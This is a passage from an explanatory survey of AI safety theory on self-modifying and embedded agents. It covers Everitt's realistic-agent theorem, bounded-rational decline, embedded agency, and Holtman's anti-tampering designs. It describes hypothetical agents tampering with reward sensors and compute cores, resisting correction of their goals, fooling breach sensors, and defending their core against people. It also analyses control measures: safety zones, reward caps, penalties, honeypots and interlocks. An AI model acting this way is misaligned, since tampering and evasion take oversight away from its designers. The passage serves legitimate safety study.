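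*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the difference to Sarsa being "on-policy", meaning that it learns about the policy the agent is following, while Q-learning is "off-policy" and learns about the best policy. Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation is wrong. Sarsa's update uses the value of the agent's next action. When something modifies the agent's actions, "next action" could mean either the action the policy selects or the action the agent carries out. Both versions are on-policy, but the first converges to the same answer as Q-learning and ignores the damage. The second accounts for the damage, but its equations do not always have a solution. The difference depends on whether the algorithm evaluates the future using the actions the agent will actually take, which is also how the ignorant and realistic formulas differ.

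### The realistic agent

Theorem 16 is the main result. Suppose an agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic formula with utility function u₁. Let πₜ be the policy running at step t, after whatever modifications the agent has made. Then for every history h that the agent reaches,

Q₁(hπₜ(h)) = Q₁(hπ₁(h)),

where Q₁ is the realistic value calculated with u₁. In other words, the policy now running always chooses an action as good as the one that the original policy would have chosen, by the original standard.

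The proof is by induction on time steps. The first action is optimal because π₁ is optimal. Suppose the policy running at some step acts optimally but installs a successor that would act suboptimally after one of the possible next percepts. Installing π₁ instead, with the same move in the world, would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. Since the agent assigns every percept a nonzero probability, installing π₁ would have strictly higher expected value. The policy was therefore not acting optimally, which is a contradiction.

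The chess agent with realistic values will therefore keep u₁ even if it discovers the command. But u₁ is computed from the reward in the agent's percepts, and Theorem 16 does not rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because it changes the input to the utility function, not the function itself.

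The theorem improves on Hibbard's because it covers *all* optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. In the table above, the ignorant agent has one optimal policy that keeps u₁ and another that ruins its play, and it calculates that the two are equally good. A designer who knows only that a safe optimal policy exists cannot tell which one the agent will follow. It doesn't matter how a realistic agent breaks ties, because two successors can tie only if they do equally well by u₁ in every situation that might come up.

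A realistic agent is also free to make harmless changes, such as installing a faster program that makes equally good moves. The designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. Such a penalty might be hard to write, because it would have to allow only the useful changes.

### What Theorem 16 assumes

The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. Suppose the chess agent always opens with the king's pawn. It may install a successor that would play badly in games opening with the queen's pawn, since it never expects to play one. This does no harm as long as the agent controls its first move. If a fault in the interface played the queen's pawn instead, the theorem would not cover the rest of the game.

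It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. An agent with only limited evidence about its modifications may misjudge them, like the polynomial-fitting learner that Wang and colleagues describe. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* adds that such an agent may no longer learn the right general lesson from a correction.

A further assumption is that beliefs and utility functions do not depend on modifications. This fails in Omohundro's third exception, where other agents respond to what they can see of the machine's utility function. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which a person, Alice, can be nice or mean to a machine that has promised to reward her for being nice. Suppose that the machine gains 10 if she is nice and loses 2 if it rewards her. Once Alice has been nice, the machine gains nothing by rewarding her, so she expects it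 to break its promise and is mean, leaving it with 0. If the machine first visibly changes its utility function to add a penalty of 5 for breaking promises, she can see that it will reward her, so she is nice. The machine then ends up with 10 − 2 = 8 by its old function, which gives it a reason to make the change. Afterwards, it has a reason to keep the new function, because changing back would lead to a broken promise, which is a loss of 5 under the new function.

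Miller and colleagues think a machine far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its utility function, while one among many close competitors might give up nearly all of its original goal. They also note that a reputation for honesty can sometimes substitute for changing it, although other agents will trust that reputation less if the machine can change its utility function.

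Ordinary learning agents break other assumptions. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, explain that a "model-free" agent, which learns the values of actions without predicting their outcomes, does not evaluate future scenarios with its current utility function. A Q-learning agent, for example, does not predict how a modification will affect its later policy. A learned reward function may also come to favour self-modification, giving an agent that maximises it a reason to modify itself.

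Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will keep pursuing u₁, which may not be what the designers want. Everitt and colleagues give several examples. A realistic agent resists designers who try to correct a mistake in u₁. If the designers intended its utility function to change as it learned about their values, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also remove the random exploration that its designers added, because exploring usually lowers its expected score.

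### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 also requires the agent to optimise perfectly, which is a strange assumption to make about an agent considering self-modification. A perfect optimiser cannot choose better actions by changing its policy. Imperfect agents have the most to gain from rewriting themselves, and the theorem does not apply to them.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies such agents in the same model. It shows that whether a nearly perfect agent loses only a little through self-modification depends on the way in which it is imperfect.

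The analysis covers four kinds of imperfect agent. An "ε-optimiser" may choose actions whose value is up to ε below the best available. The other three choose perfectly, but one has a slightly wrong utility function, one has slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, and one has a discount factor that is too low. The table shows the most that each kind can lose, measured by the correct utility function, beliefs and discount factor. In the first three rows, the correct discount factor, γ, is 0.9, so the most that any agent could collect is 10. In the last row, γ is 0.99, so the most is 100.

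| Imperfection | Largest possible loss | Does it grow over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions up to 0.01 below the best | 0.01 at the first step, 10 by step 67 | yes |
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 | no |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | no |
| Discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 | about 87 | no |

In the last three rows, the agent still optimises perfectly by its own slightly mistaken standard, so Theorem 16 applies and each successor is as good by that standard as the first policy was. The initial error can still lead to a much worse choice. Suppose the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99. It values seven good steps followed by nothing at 5.2, and nothing for seven steps followed by good ones forever at 4.8, so it prefers the first. With the correct discount factor, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. The agent makes this mistake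 whether or not it can modify itself.

An ε-optimiser can get steadily worse. Tětek and colleagues prove that its expected loss at step t, compared with what its original policy would have achieved from there, is at most

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step, when the agent chooses its first successor. An error of at most ε at the first step therefore leaves room for a loss of up to ε / γ^(t−1) later. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the limit grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

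| Step | Largest expected loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. At every step it can either work, which earns 1, or idle, which earns 0. Each of its policies installs the next one in a long series. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies work and all the later ones idle, so the agent earns nothing from step 67 onwards. Discounted to the first step, the reward lost by idling is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, just under 0.01, so the first policy qualifies as an ε-optimiser.

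An agent with one fixed policy could also work for 66 steps and then stop. But if its planning software keeps its errors below ε in every situation, it must notice at step 67 that it would now lose 10 by idling. An agent that replaces its software can lose this protection, because the limit on errors applies only to the old software.

Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. If γ is 0.99, the same ε takes more than 900 steps to produce a total loss. Someone who really values the future at the agent's discount rate has little reason to worry, since the whole decline lowers value by at most 0.01 when discounted to the first step. The result matters when designers choose a discount factor for convenience, perhaps because planning far ahead takes too much computation, but still care about what the agent does later.

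These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline this fast. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time. On the other hand, an error of 0.01 is small compared with that of the fruit-picking robot, which plans only two steps ahead and collects 10 instead of a possible 18, even before any self-modification. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

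### When can an agent plan as if its policy were fixed?

An agent is ignorant if its planning model treats its policy as fixed. For an agent that cannot reach its own core, such as the robot vacuum cleaner, the ignorant and realistic formulas give the same values, so this simplification is harmless. It may also be harmless for an agent that can reach its core, if every harmful change requires the agent to give something up and brings no reward. The chess agent that has to give up a move to enter the command is an example.

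The simplification is dangerous when damage comes with a reward, as with the whisky and the shortcut, because the agent then chooses the damage. It can also make an agent refuse changes that would help. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and could give up one step's work to install a core that raises its earnings to 1.5 per step. With γ at 0.9, installing the core is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, against 10 for carrying on without it. An ignorant robot values installing it at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it turns the core down.

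Designers can correct both mistakes by adding the policy to the agent's planning model and giving the agent a realistic value function. But an agent that can see the benefit of rewriting itself will sometimes do so, and if it is an ε-optimiser, Theorem 16 no longer guarantees that its successors will be as good as it was. Neither way of calculating value makes self-modification safe for an imperfect agent that can change its own policy.

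## Can a model do without a line between agent and world?

Every model so far has a part that no action can alter, whether an interpreter, a device that runs the code, or a rule for how damaged cores behave. Some researchers think the problem starts earlier, when the modeller splits the world into an agent and an environment. They want a theory that begins with a single physical world and treats the agent as part of it.

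### What the line was doing

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can affect it only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Alexei can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures, and compare the results of different presses. He never has to think about his own brain, because the controller can't affect it. Emmy has no such function, because her choice of action is itself a fact about her world.

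Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings, so she can rebuild herself and accidents can damage her. In the standard model, the same policy acts today and tomorrow, but for Emmy, whoever acts tomorrow is an object she has to make predictions about. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between keeping one's own goals the same and building a successor that shares them.

Emmy also has to trust a successor without being able to predict its every move, and such trust is hard to put into formal logic. Suppose she must press a button once, on any day she likes. If she trusts tomorrow's Emmy to press it, she need not press it today. If every later Emmy reasons the same way, nobody ever presses it. *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper by Fallenstein and Soares, describes such endless postponement in a logical model of a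 self-modifying agent. Another problem, according to Demski and Garrabrant, is that agents are inconsistent if they trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning.

Emmy's model of the world must also fit inside the world. A robot with one kilobyte of memory would need all of it to store an exact copy of its contents, leaving no room to model the orchard. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of complete possible worlds and rules some out as evidence comes in, but Emmy cannot store even one complete entry. Her model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and then build the road to prove it wrong.

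The loss of the function causes the strangest problem. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking $5 pays more, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Now consider this statement:

P: if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0.

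If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5, making the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent would not have taken the $10. So the agent can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this can also prove P. With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

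Making the agent slightly unsure of its own actions often doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be insane in that case. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

An outside observer can easily see that the agent should take the $10 by imagining a different agent in its place. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, this already separates the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of what solving the problem requires. The standard model assumes that separation from the start, so the problem doesn't arise there.

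### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by letting the environment do the agent's computing. Their starting point is the standard value of a policy π after a history h, as the AI researcher Shane Legg used it to define a measure of intelligence:

V(π, h) = Σ π(a | h) Σ ξ(o | ha) [r + V(π, hao)].

The first sum runs over actions a and the second over observations o. The term ξ gives the probability of each observation, averaged over many possible environments, and r is the reward that accompanies that observation. The same π appears on both sides of the equation.

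In the space-time embedded version, πₜ stands for everything in the agent's part of memory at step t, including its program. The value formula becomes

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum is over everything the memory might contain next. ρ gives the probability of each possibility, u scores the sequence of contents so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. Actions and observations no longer appear in the formula, because they are now part of how the world gets from one set of contents to the next. Each step of a run contributes a single probability, given by ρ, instead of the standard model's separate probabilities for the policy and the environment.

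The designers choose only the first program, π₁. The optimal agent is the π₁ with the highest value among all programs of at most l bits, where l is the maximum length the designers are prepared to write. After the first step, this limit no longer applies, and the environment may lengthen, edit or erase the program.

In the earlier example, the shortcut gives a reward of 3 but has an even chance of destroying the robot's core. The designers can install either a "worker" program, which earns 1 per step, or a "shortcut" program, which takes the shortcut once and then switches to the worker program if the core survives.

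| First program | Next contents | Probability | Utility of the step | Value from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worker | worker | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| shortcut | worker | ½ | 3 | 10 |
| shortcut | wreckage | ½ | 3 | 0 |

With weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the worker is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the shortcut program is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. Orseau and Ring scale weights and utilities so that totals stay between 0 and 1, which does not affect the comparison. An MDP with the core in its state gives the same two values, but it has to assign an "action" to a dead robot, which this model does not have to do.

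Orseau and Ring also describe an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The designers choose the starting states of a small square of cells, and the surrounding cells may start in any state. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The square need not contain any representation of the utility function. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and πₜ is then just whichever part of the grid the utility function evaluates.

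An agent in this framework can in principle predict that its programmers will send it new code, or act to improve the computer that runs it. Orseau and Ring note that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can do this as defined.

The framework also has drawbacks. Once an environment contains the agent's code, it can give a reward of 0 to one particular program and 1 to every other. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reinforcement learning agent is, in the long run, as good as every other agent in all environments. A best program still exists for any given ρ, because there are only finitely many programs of at most l bits. But ρ has to describe the whole universe, including how it runs computers, and Orseau and Ring say that "we greatly lack insight" into it. They also concede that the framework may be a step backward for narrow tasks, since hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes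 an agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

The framework does not entirely remove the line between agent and world. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the first program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices, although those programmers are also part of the environment. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and picks an agent to put into it. Emmy cannot reason from outside reality. The framework specifies which program would be best for her, but not how she could work that out.

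### Agents that predict their own actions

A more recent approach keeps actions and percepts but has the agent learn about its own behaviour the same way it learns about everything else. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues took a first step in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) with an agent called Self-AIXI. AIXI plans its whole future assuming that it will always act optimally. Self-AIXI has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about which policy it is running. It averages the first set into a prediction of percepts, ξ, and the second into a prediction of its own actions, ζ. It then takes the action that would have the highest value if ζ chose all later actions.

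The agent optimises only one action at a time, but it can effectively plan further ahead as ζ learns. Each choice improves slightly on what ζ predicted, and ζ learns to predict these improvements. Once ζ predicts an agent that looks one step ahead, adding one more step of planning amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's.

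*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) examines those assumptions. One, which Catt and colleagues did not prove, is that ζ gives some probability to the policy Self-AIXI actually follows. The paper shows how to satisfy it. Another concerns the agent's predictions about actions it would not normally take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, but the paper gives a counterexample. In one computable environment, an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead never settles on the best behaviour, even though its hypotheses include the truth.

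Self-AIXI still keeps agent and world apart in its beliefs, because its actions tell it only about its policy and its percepts only about its environment. The 2025 paper merges the two sets of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is now a "universe" λ, which gives probabilities for the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts. The agent's overall prediction ρ is the weighted average of these universes, and it adjusts the weights after its own actions as well as after its percepts:

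w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

If the agent walks to the far row, universes in which it was likely to do so gain weight.

The main theorem about prediction assumes that the agent gives positive weight to the true universe, a condition called a "grain of truth". Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even if the world keeps changing. The total prediction loss also has a limit. With a starting weight of 1/1,024, for example, it never exceeds log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however long the run.

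The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the true universe contains the agent. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those environments can contain AIXI. Adding one that does changes what AIXI will do, which changes the environment that needs to be added.

The paper breaks this circle with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computer can. Programs may query the oracle about themselves, which can create a contradiction. Suppose a program queries whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. A *reflective oracle* avoids the contradiction by tossing a fair coin to choose its answer, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Earlier researchers had proved that such oracles exist. The 2025 paper uses one to define an agent that plans without any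 time limit, and proves that universes containing such agents are on the agent's own list, provided the rest of the environment can run on a machine with the same oracle.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee good behaviour. The theorem covers the path the agent actually takes, so the agent may never get evidence against a false belief about an action it hasn't tried. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy, however bad, there are beliefs that make it look optimal and that experience never contradicts. For example, an orchard robot might believe that walking to the far row would be a sign that it lives in a ruined orchard. It would then never walk there, so it would never find out that the belief was false.

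### Can such an agent foresee damage to itself?

The set of universes includes one in which a robot takes the shortcut and then stands still forever. A universe can also stop producing output. The paper suggests assigning the missing probability to a special symbol meaning that the universe, and the agent with it, has ceased to exist. So the agent can represent damage, at least through its effects on later actions and percepts. Whether the agent takes the damage into account depends on how it plans.

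Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two universes that its sensors cannot distinguish. In one, its core survives the shortcut and it goes back to work. In the other, the shortcut destroys the core and the robot stands still. A one-step planner relies on its self-predictions for everything after the next action. After the shortcut, it expects to be working or standing still with equal probability, so it values the shortcut at 3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 7.5 and stays at work.

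The paper's optimal planner searches for the best policy, and when it evaluates a policy, it replaces its predictions of its own actions with the actions that policy prescribes. To evaluate "take the shortcut, then work", it calculates the reward it would get if it worked after the shortcut. The robot works after the shortcut only in the universe where its core survived, so the planner discards the universe where the core was damaged. It gets a value of 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 and takes the shortcut. Its beliefs include the correct probability of damage, but it doesn't use that probability when it plans. Under the paper's definitions, planning two steps ahead instead of one is enough to cause this mistake.

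Treating its own actions as evidence also gives the embedded agent the benefit that the paper emphasises most. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. An agent that treats its opponent as part of a separate environment defects, even against an exact copy of itself. The embedded agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so it can cooperate. This reasoning works well when the other agent resembles it, but badly when the action is evidence that its own core is intact.

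The paper's second construction replaces the reflective oracle with a "reflective universal inductor", whose oracle answers questions only about the agent's own kind of prediction. When a universe gets stuck, a reflective oracle reassigns the missing probability to ordinary outputs, so the universe appears to carry on. The inductor leaves that probability missing, which suits mortal agents better. However, it supports only approximate planners that look a limited number of steps ahead, and it requires all agents to start with the same prior weights.

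Neither construction explains how an agent should decide whether to rewrite itself. The paper lists safe changes to an agent's own decision algorithm or goals among the problems it leaves open.

### Who decides where the agent ends?

Even in the 2025 paper, someone must specify which symbols in a universe are actions and which are percepts. Every universe then splits into a policy, λ(a | h), and an environment, λ(e | ha). The agent is uncertain about both, but the line between them remains. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy doesn't have well-defined channels for actions and percepts.

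*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests why the line between agent and world keeps reappearing in models. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that the boundary between a system and its surroundings also depends on the frame of reference. On this view, one engineer may count the battery as part of the orchard robot and another as part of the orchard, and neither is wrong.

However, the choice of where to draw the boundary is only partly free. If the battery has an unnoticed crack, the robot may pass the independence test for a fixed policy under one boundary and fail it under another. Moving the boundary also doesn't change whether the robot's arm can reach its processor.

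### What the embedded models cost

| Model | Does a best agent exist? | Can a computer find it? | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP with a fixed policy | yes, and it need not change over time | yes, if the model is small and fully known | many results about values, learning and safety |
| Space-time embedded agent | yes, for a given ρ and length limit | not in general, though the best program is itself finite | little about how the best program behaves |
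| Self-AIXI | yes, it is AIXI | no | convergence to AIXI under strong assumptions |
| Embedded universal agent | yes, with a reflective oracle | no | accurate prediction, given a grain of truth |

The models that most fully describe the agent's place in the world are the least useful for a designer's calculations. The 2025 paper says that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lose the grain of truth, and asks whether the benefits would then fade gradually or collapse. It also assumes that all agents share one oracle, which fixes in advance how their predictions of each other fit together.

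Holtman, who prefers to keep the fixed policy and treat it as a requirement on the machine, calls the embedded-agency programme "highly speculative". Demski and Garrabrant would accept part of this criticism. They describe their work as an intellectual puzzle and do not try to settle whether AI safety depends on solving it. They do not predict that a future system will fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals", or expect anyone to build one that searches for proofs about $5 and $10. They compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist who studies an impractically slow program because it helps explain programs that do run.

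Demski and Garrabrant argue that the trouble with Emmy shows researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency. Developers who relied on those concepts to build powerful systems would be in a bad position, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that ordinary work on more capable systems will clear up all the confusion. They concede in a footnote that evolution produced human brains without any understanding of agency.

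Work since 2019 partly supports their argument. One of their puzzles, how an agent can hold consistent beliefs about a world that contains it, now has a precise solution, but that solution requires an incomputable oracle. The puzzle that matters most for self-modification, how an agent can change itself and still pursue the same goals, has no precise solution yet. A designer who has to protect a particular robot's processor this year will get more help from an MDP whose state includes the core.

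## How could designers keep the running policy unmodified?

Designers who treat the fixed policy as a requirement have to prevent anything, including the agent's own actions, from changing what the compute core does. In the counterfactual planning paper, Holtman examines this problem for an imagined agent with high general intelligence. The discussion starts with the agent's motives because a barrier that prevents accidental changes may not stop an agent that has a reason to get past it.

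### The motive

In the example, an agent makes paperclips, and a sensor in the factory counts them and sends the count to the agent's core at every step. The count arrives in the core's input registers, the memory cells that hold incoming signals, and the reward function reads it there. To compare plans, the agent predicts the number each plan will put in the registers.

The designers want clips, but the reward depends on the registers. If the planning model is accurate enough, the agent can find three ways to raise the number:

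- make more paperclips;
- alter the sensor so that it reports more clips than there are;
- alter the core so that high numbers appear in the registers directly.

Altering the sensor or the core is tampering. Holtman considers altering the core worse, because this may also damage other things inside it, such as safety software. The agent may cause this damage without wanting to, by moving parts of the core out of the way to reach the registers.

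A factory can make only a limited number of clips, but Holtman supposes that tampering could set the count to something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A plan with a 1% chance of doing so has an expected reward of 10⁹⁹⁹⁸, far more than any plan without tampering. A realistic agent has the same incentive to tamper, because tampering changes only the input to its utility function.

The agent could also tamper with the link between the sensor and the core. In the July 2020 paper, where the agent runs a car factory, Holtman imagines it digging up the sensor's cable and feeding in false data. Strong encryption on the link blocks this, but the agent could still attack either end of the cable.

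### Distance, barriers and breach sensors

In the car factory design, the core has its own building, some distance from the production line. Cables, mostly underground, connect the core to the factory's sensors and machines. The agent also controls several mobile robots by radio and could drive one into the core's building.

A safety zone of mostly empty space extends five metres from the core in every direction. Sensors on the core's surface monitor the zone. When a new object enters, they alert people outside and send a signal to the core, where the reward function subtracts a penalty. If the agent's design includes random exploratory actions, the core stops taking them during a breach, so a robot already inside won't make random movements next to the processor. Designers can also enlarge the zone, add strong walls, or combine radar with ultrasound and video. Back-up power supplies keep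 the core running long enough to shut the agent down safely if the mains fail.

Holtman compares the five-metre figure, which isn't derived from a theorem, to the safety factor in bridge building, where an engineer might divide the rated strength of the steel by 3 to allow for whatever the calculations leave out. Engineers choose such numbers within what Holtman calls a safety culture, a profession's written and unwritten rules for making decisions that the evidence alone cannot settle. Bridge builders have a well-developed safety culture, and their problem is easier in one respect, because they don't have to plan for an agent that might search for weaknesses in the design.

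Holtman concedes that no design is completely secure against the most motivated attackers. But the designers write the reward function, so they have some control over how motivated the agent is to attack.

### Capping the reward

The simplest change is to limit the reward for each step:

R = min(M, count).

Here M is a high estimate of how many clips the factory could ever make in one step. Holtman uses 5,000. Whatever number the agent forces into the registers, it now earns at most 5,000 per step, so the most it can collect by tampering is

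B = M + γM + γ²M + … = M / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, B is 5,000 / (1 − 0.99) = 500,000. The plan with a 1% chance of success was worth 10⁹⁹⁹⁸ before, but that chance now adds at most 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 to the plan's value.

The cap doesn't reduce the production lost to tampering, because a robot breaking into the core is not making paperclips. Suppose the factory makes 2,500 clips per step, so that honest work is worth 250,000. If tampering is certain to succeed but stops production for n steps, it is worth 0.99ⁿ × 500,000, which is more than 250,000 only if n is 68 or less. If distance and walls make tampering take longer than that, the cap alone is enough to keep the agent at work. But if a robot can do it in ten steps, tampering is worth about 452,000, and the designers need another measure.

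The cap M is hard to choose well. If M is lower than the number of clips the factory can make, the agent has no reason to make the rest. If M is far higher, the agent has more to gain from tampering. For the car factory, Holtman sets the cap at twice the production expected over the next few months. People can adjust it as production changes, which is one of several authorised changes that a fixed policy can allow for.

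### Penalising a breach

In the paperclip design, Holtman puts one safety zone around the core and another around the sensor that counts the clips. The reward function subtracts a penalty for every step on which the breach sensors report an intruder:

R = min(M, count) − β × B × breach,

where "breach" is 1 during a breach and 0 otherwise. Tampering can never earn more than B, so any β above 1 is enough if the sensors never miss.

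Suppose they do miss, and the agent finds a plan with a 99% chance of reaching the core unnoticed. With β at 200, the penalty is 200 × 500,000, or 100 million. A 1% chance of paying it costs 1 million on average. That is 2B, twice the most that tampering could earn, so the agent stays away. The break-even value of β is about 100. More generally, if q is the agent's estimate of the chance that the sensors will notice it, β must be above 1/q:

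| Chance of detection, q | Break-even β | Penalty per step of breach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 million |
| 10% | 10 | 5 million |
| 1% | 100 | 50 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 5 billion |

Holtman warns in both papers against choosing an enormous β to avoid worrying about q, because the agent would then have a strong incentive to defend the zone against everyone else. Suppose storms, animals and lost visitors together cause a one-step breach once in a million steps. With β at 200, the agent would lose an average of 100 per step to these breaches, so it would give up as many as 100 of its 2,500 clips per step to prevent them. With β at 20,000, it would lose 10,000 per step, four times what the factory produces. The agent would then do better to stop making clips and guard the building, if that kept intruders out. Its defences might also endanger people who never meant to attack the core.

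Better sensors reduce this problem. If the chance of detection rises from 1% to 50%, the designers can divide β by 50, and the agent's incentive to defend the zone shrinks by the same factor.

The designers may also have overlooked an easy way to fool the sensors. Holtman therefore proposes a decoy, or *honeypot*. The designers install a button with its own safety zone and offer a reward larger than B for pressing it. The penalty for breaching this zone is larger than the reward but smaller than the penalty at the core. Suppose the reward is 2B and the penalty 3B, against 200B at the core. An agent that can fool the sensors 99% of the time expects 2B − 0.03B = 1.97B from the button. From the core it expects, at best, B − 2B, a loss. It therefore presses the button, which shuts it down.

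The honeypot works only if the agent lacks the resources to attack both it and the core at the same time, and only if the agent doesn't plan around the shutdown. Whether it does depends on its planning model.

Neither the penalty nor the honeypot stops an agent from staying outside the safety zone and staging a scene that the production sensor wrongly registers as finished goods. Holtman's car factory design addresses this by letting people correct the reward function once they discover the trick.

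### What the agent knows about its core

A penalty deters the agent only if its planning model predicts the penalty. Likewise, the agent has a reason to change the registers only if the model predicts that a robot's arm can change them.

The planning model may leave the core out. Holtman notes that a learning system's predictions might treat the core as a Platonic entity, which no physical attack can affect. An agent with such a model may never develop a motive to attack its core, but it also has no reason to be careful with it. If the fastest route from the wire store to the production line runs through the core's building, a robot guided by this model will drive through the building unless the breach penalty deters it. An ignorant agent makes the same kind of mistake when it accepts a reward that comes with damage to itself.

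Including the core in the planning model restores the agent's motive to tamper. It prevents accidents only if the model also predicts that a wrecked processor sends no more commands. In the planning worlds of Holtman's 2021 paper, the policy keeps supplying actions even after the predicted hardware is destroyed, so the agent has no reason to avoid damaging the processor, even if the model contains the registers and all the circuits around them. Holtman describes such an agent as mostly indifferent to what happens to the atoms between its input and output registers.

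| Planning model | Predicts a gain from altering the registers? | Predicts a loss from wrecking the processor? |
|---|---|---|
| Core left out | no | no |
| Core included, but actions continue regardless | yes | no |
| Core included, and later actions depend on it | yes | yes |

An agent that models its later actions as depending on the core would protect its processor, but it could still tamper with the processor's registers, taking care not to break anything else.

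The designers may not be able to choose among these models, because the learning system builds the model from what the agent observes. According to Holtman, whether the model includes knowledge of the core depends on the details of the learning system. The agent might learn about the core by observing parts of its own hardware or reading its design documents on the internet.

A model that includes the core can also make planning useless. Suppose the agent has ordered wire every Monday, and the wire has always come on Tuesday. One model predicts a delivery whenever the agent places an order. Another contains a copy of the agent's program, calculates that the program orders wire on Mondays, and predicts a delivery every Tuesday, whatever action the agent is considering. Both models fit the record perfectly. But an agent that used the second model to compare ordering with not ordering would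 expect the same delivery either way, and might stop ordering.

Holtman's remedies are to prefer simpler models and to add some random exploration. The exploration would put a few Mondays without an order into the record. It helps less near the core, because the core turns it off during a breach, so the agent has to predict what happens there mainly from its experience elsewhere.

### Planning in an altered model

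In Holtman's *counterfactual planning*, designers deliberately give the agent an inaccurate model to plan with. The agent works out the best action for this altered world and takes that action in the real one. The agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead is one example.

In another example, the design protects the safety software in the core. A *safety interlock* stops a machine when certain conditions hold. One of Holtman's interlocks stops the agent when its expected total reward exceeds a limit, U_max. If the reward had no cap, a plan to put 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the registers would trigger this interlock at once. The agent's planning world contains no interlock, so in that world the agent keeps acting whatever happens. Disabling the interlock would therefore use up resources and gain the agent nothing.

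The honeypot relies on the same omission. The agent plans to press the button, collect the reward and carry on, so it has no reason to disable the interlock first. The designers must consider the cap when they choose the limit. If paperclips are the only source of reward, no plan can be worth more than B, so a limit of 500,000 or higher would never stop the agent.

Designers can also add things to the planning world. Suppose its starting state is a readable list of objects with their positions and movements, from paperclips down to the transistors in the core. Before each round of planning, a program could edit this list to include a wall around the core. Tampering would then seem to the agent to take a lot of resources, so it would leave the core alone, even though the real core has no wall. Holtman suggests that designers could also give the people in the planning world weapons that real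 people lack, so that the agent is less willing to start a fight over resources.

A program can also search a readable list of predicted states for objects that should not be in the safety zone, which gives a check in addition to the physical sensors. This check can still miss a breach if the agent has inaccurate observations of where things are.

An agent that expects the imaginary wall to stop a falling crate may swing heavy loads past the core with too little care. The designers could reduce this risk by putting the wall well inside the safety zone, so that the agent would still expect a penalty if a crate entered the zone.

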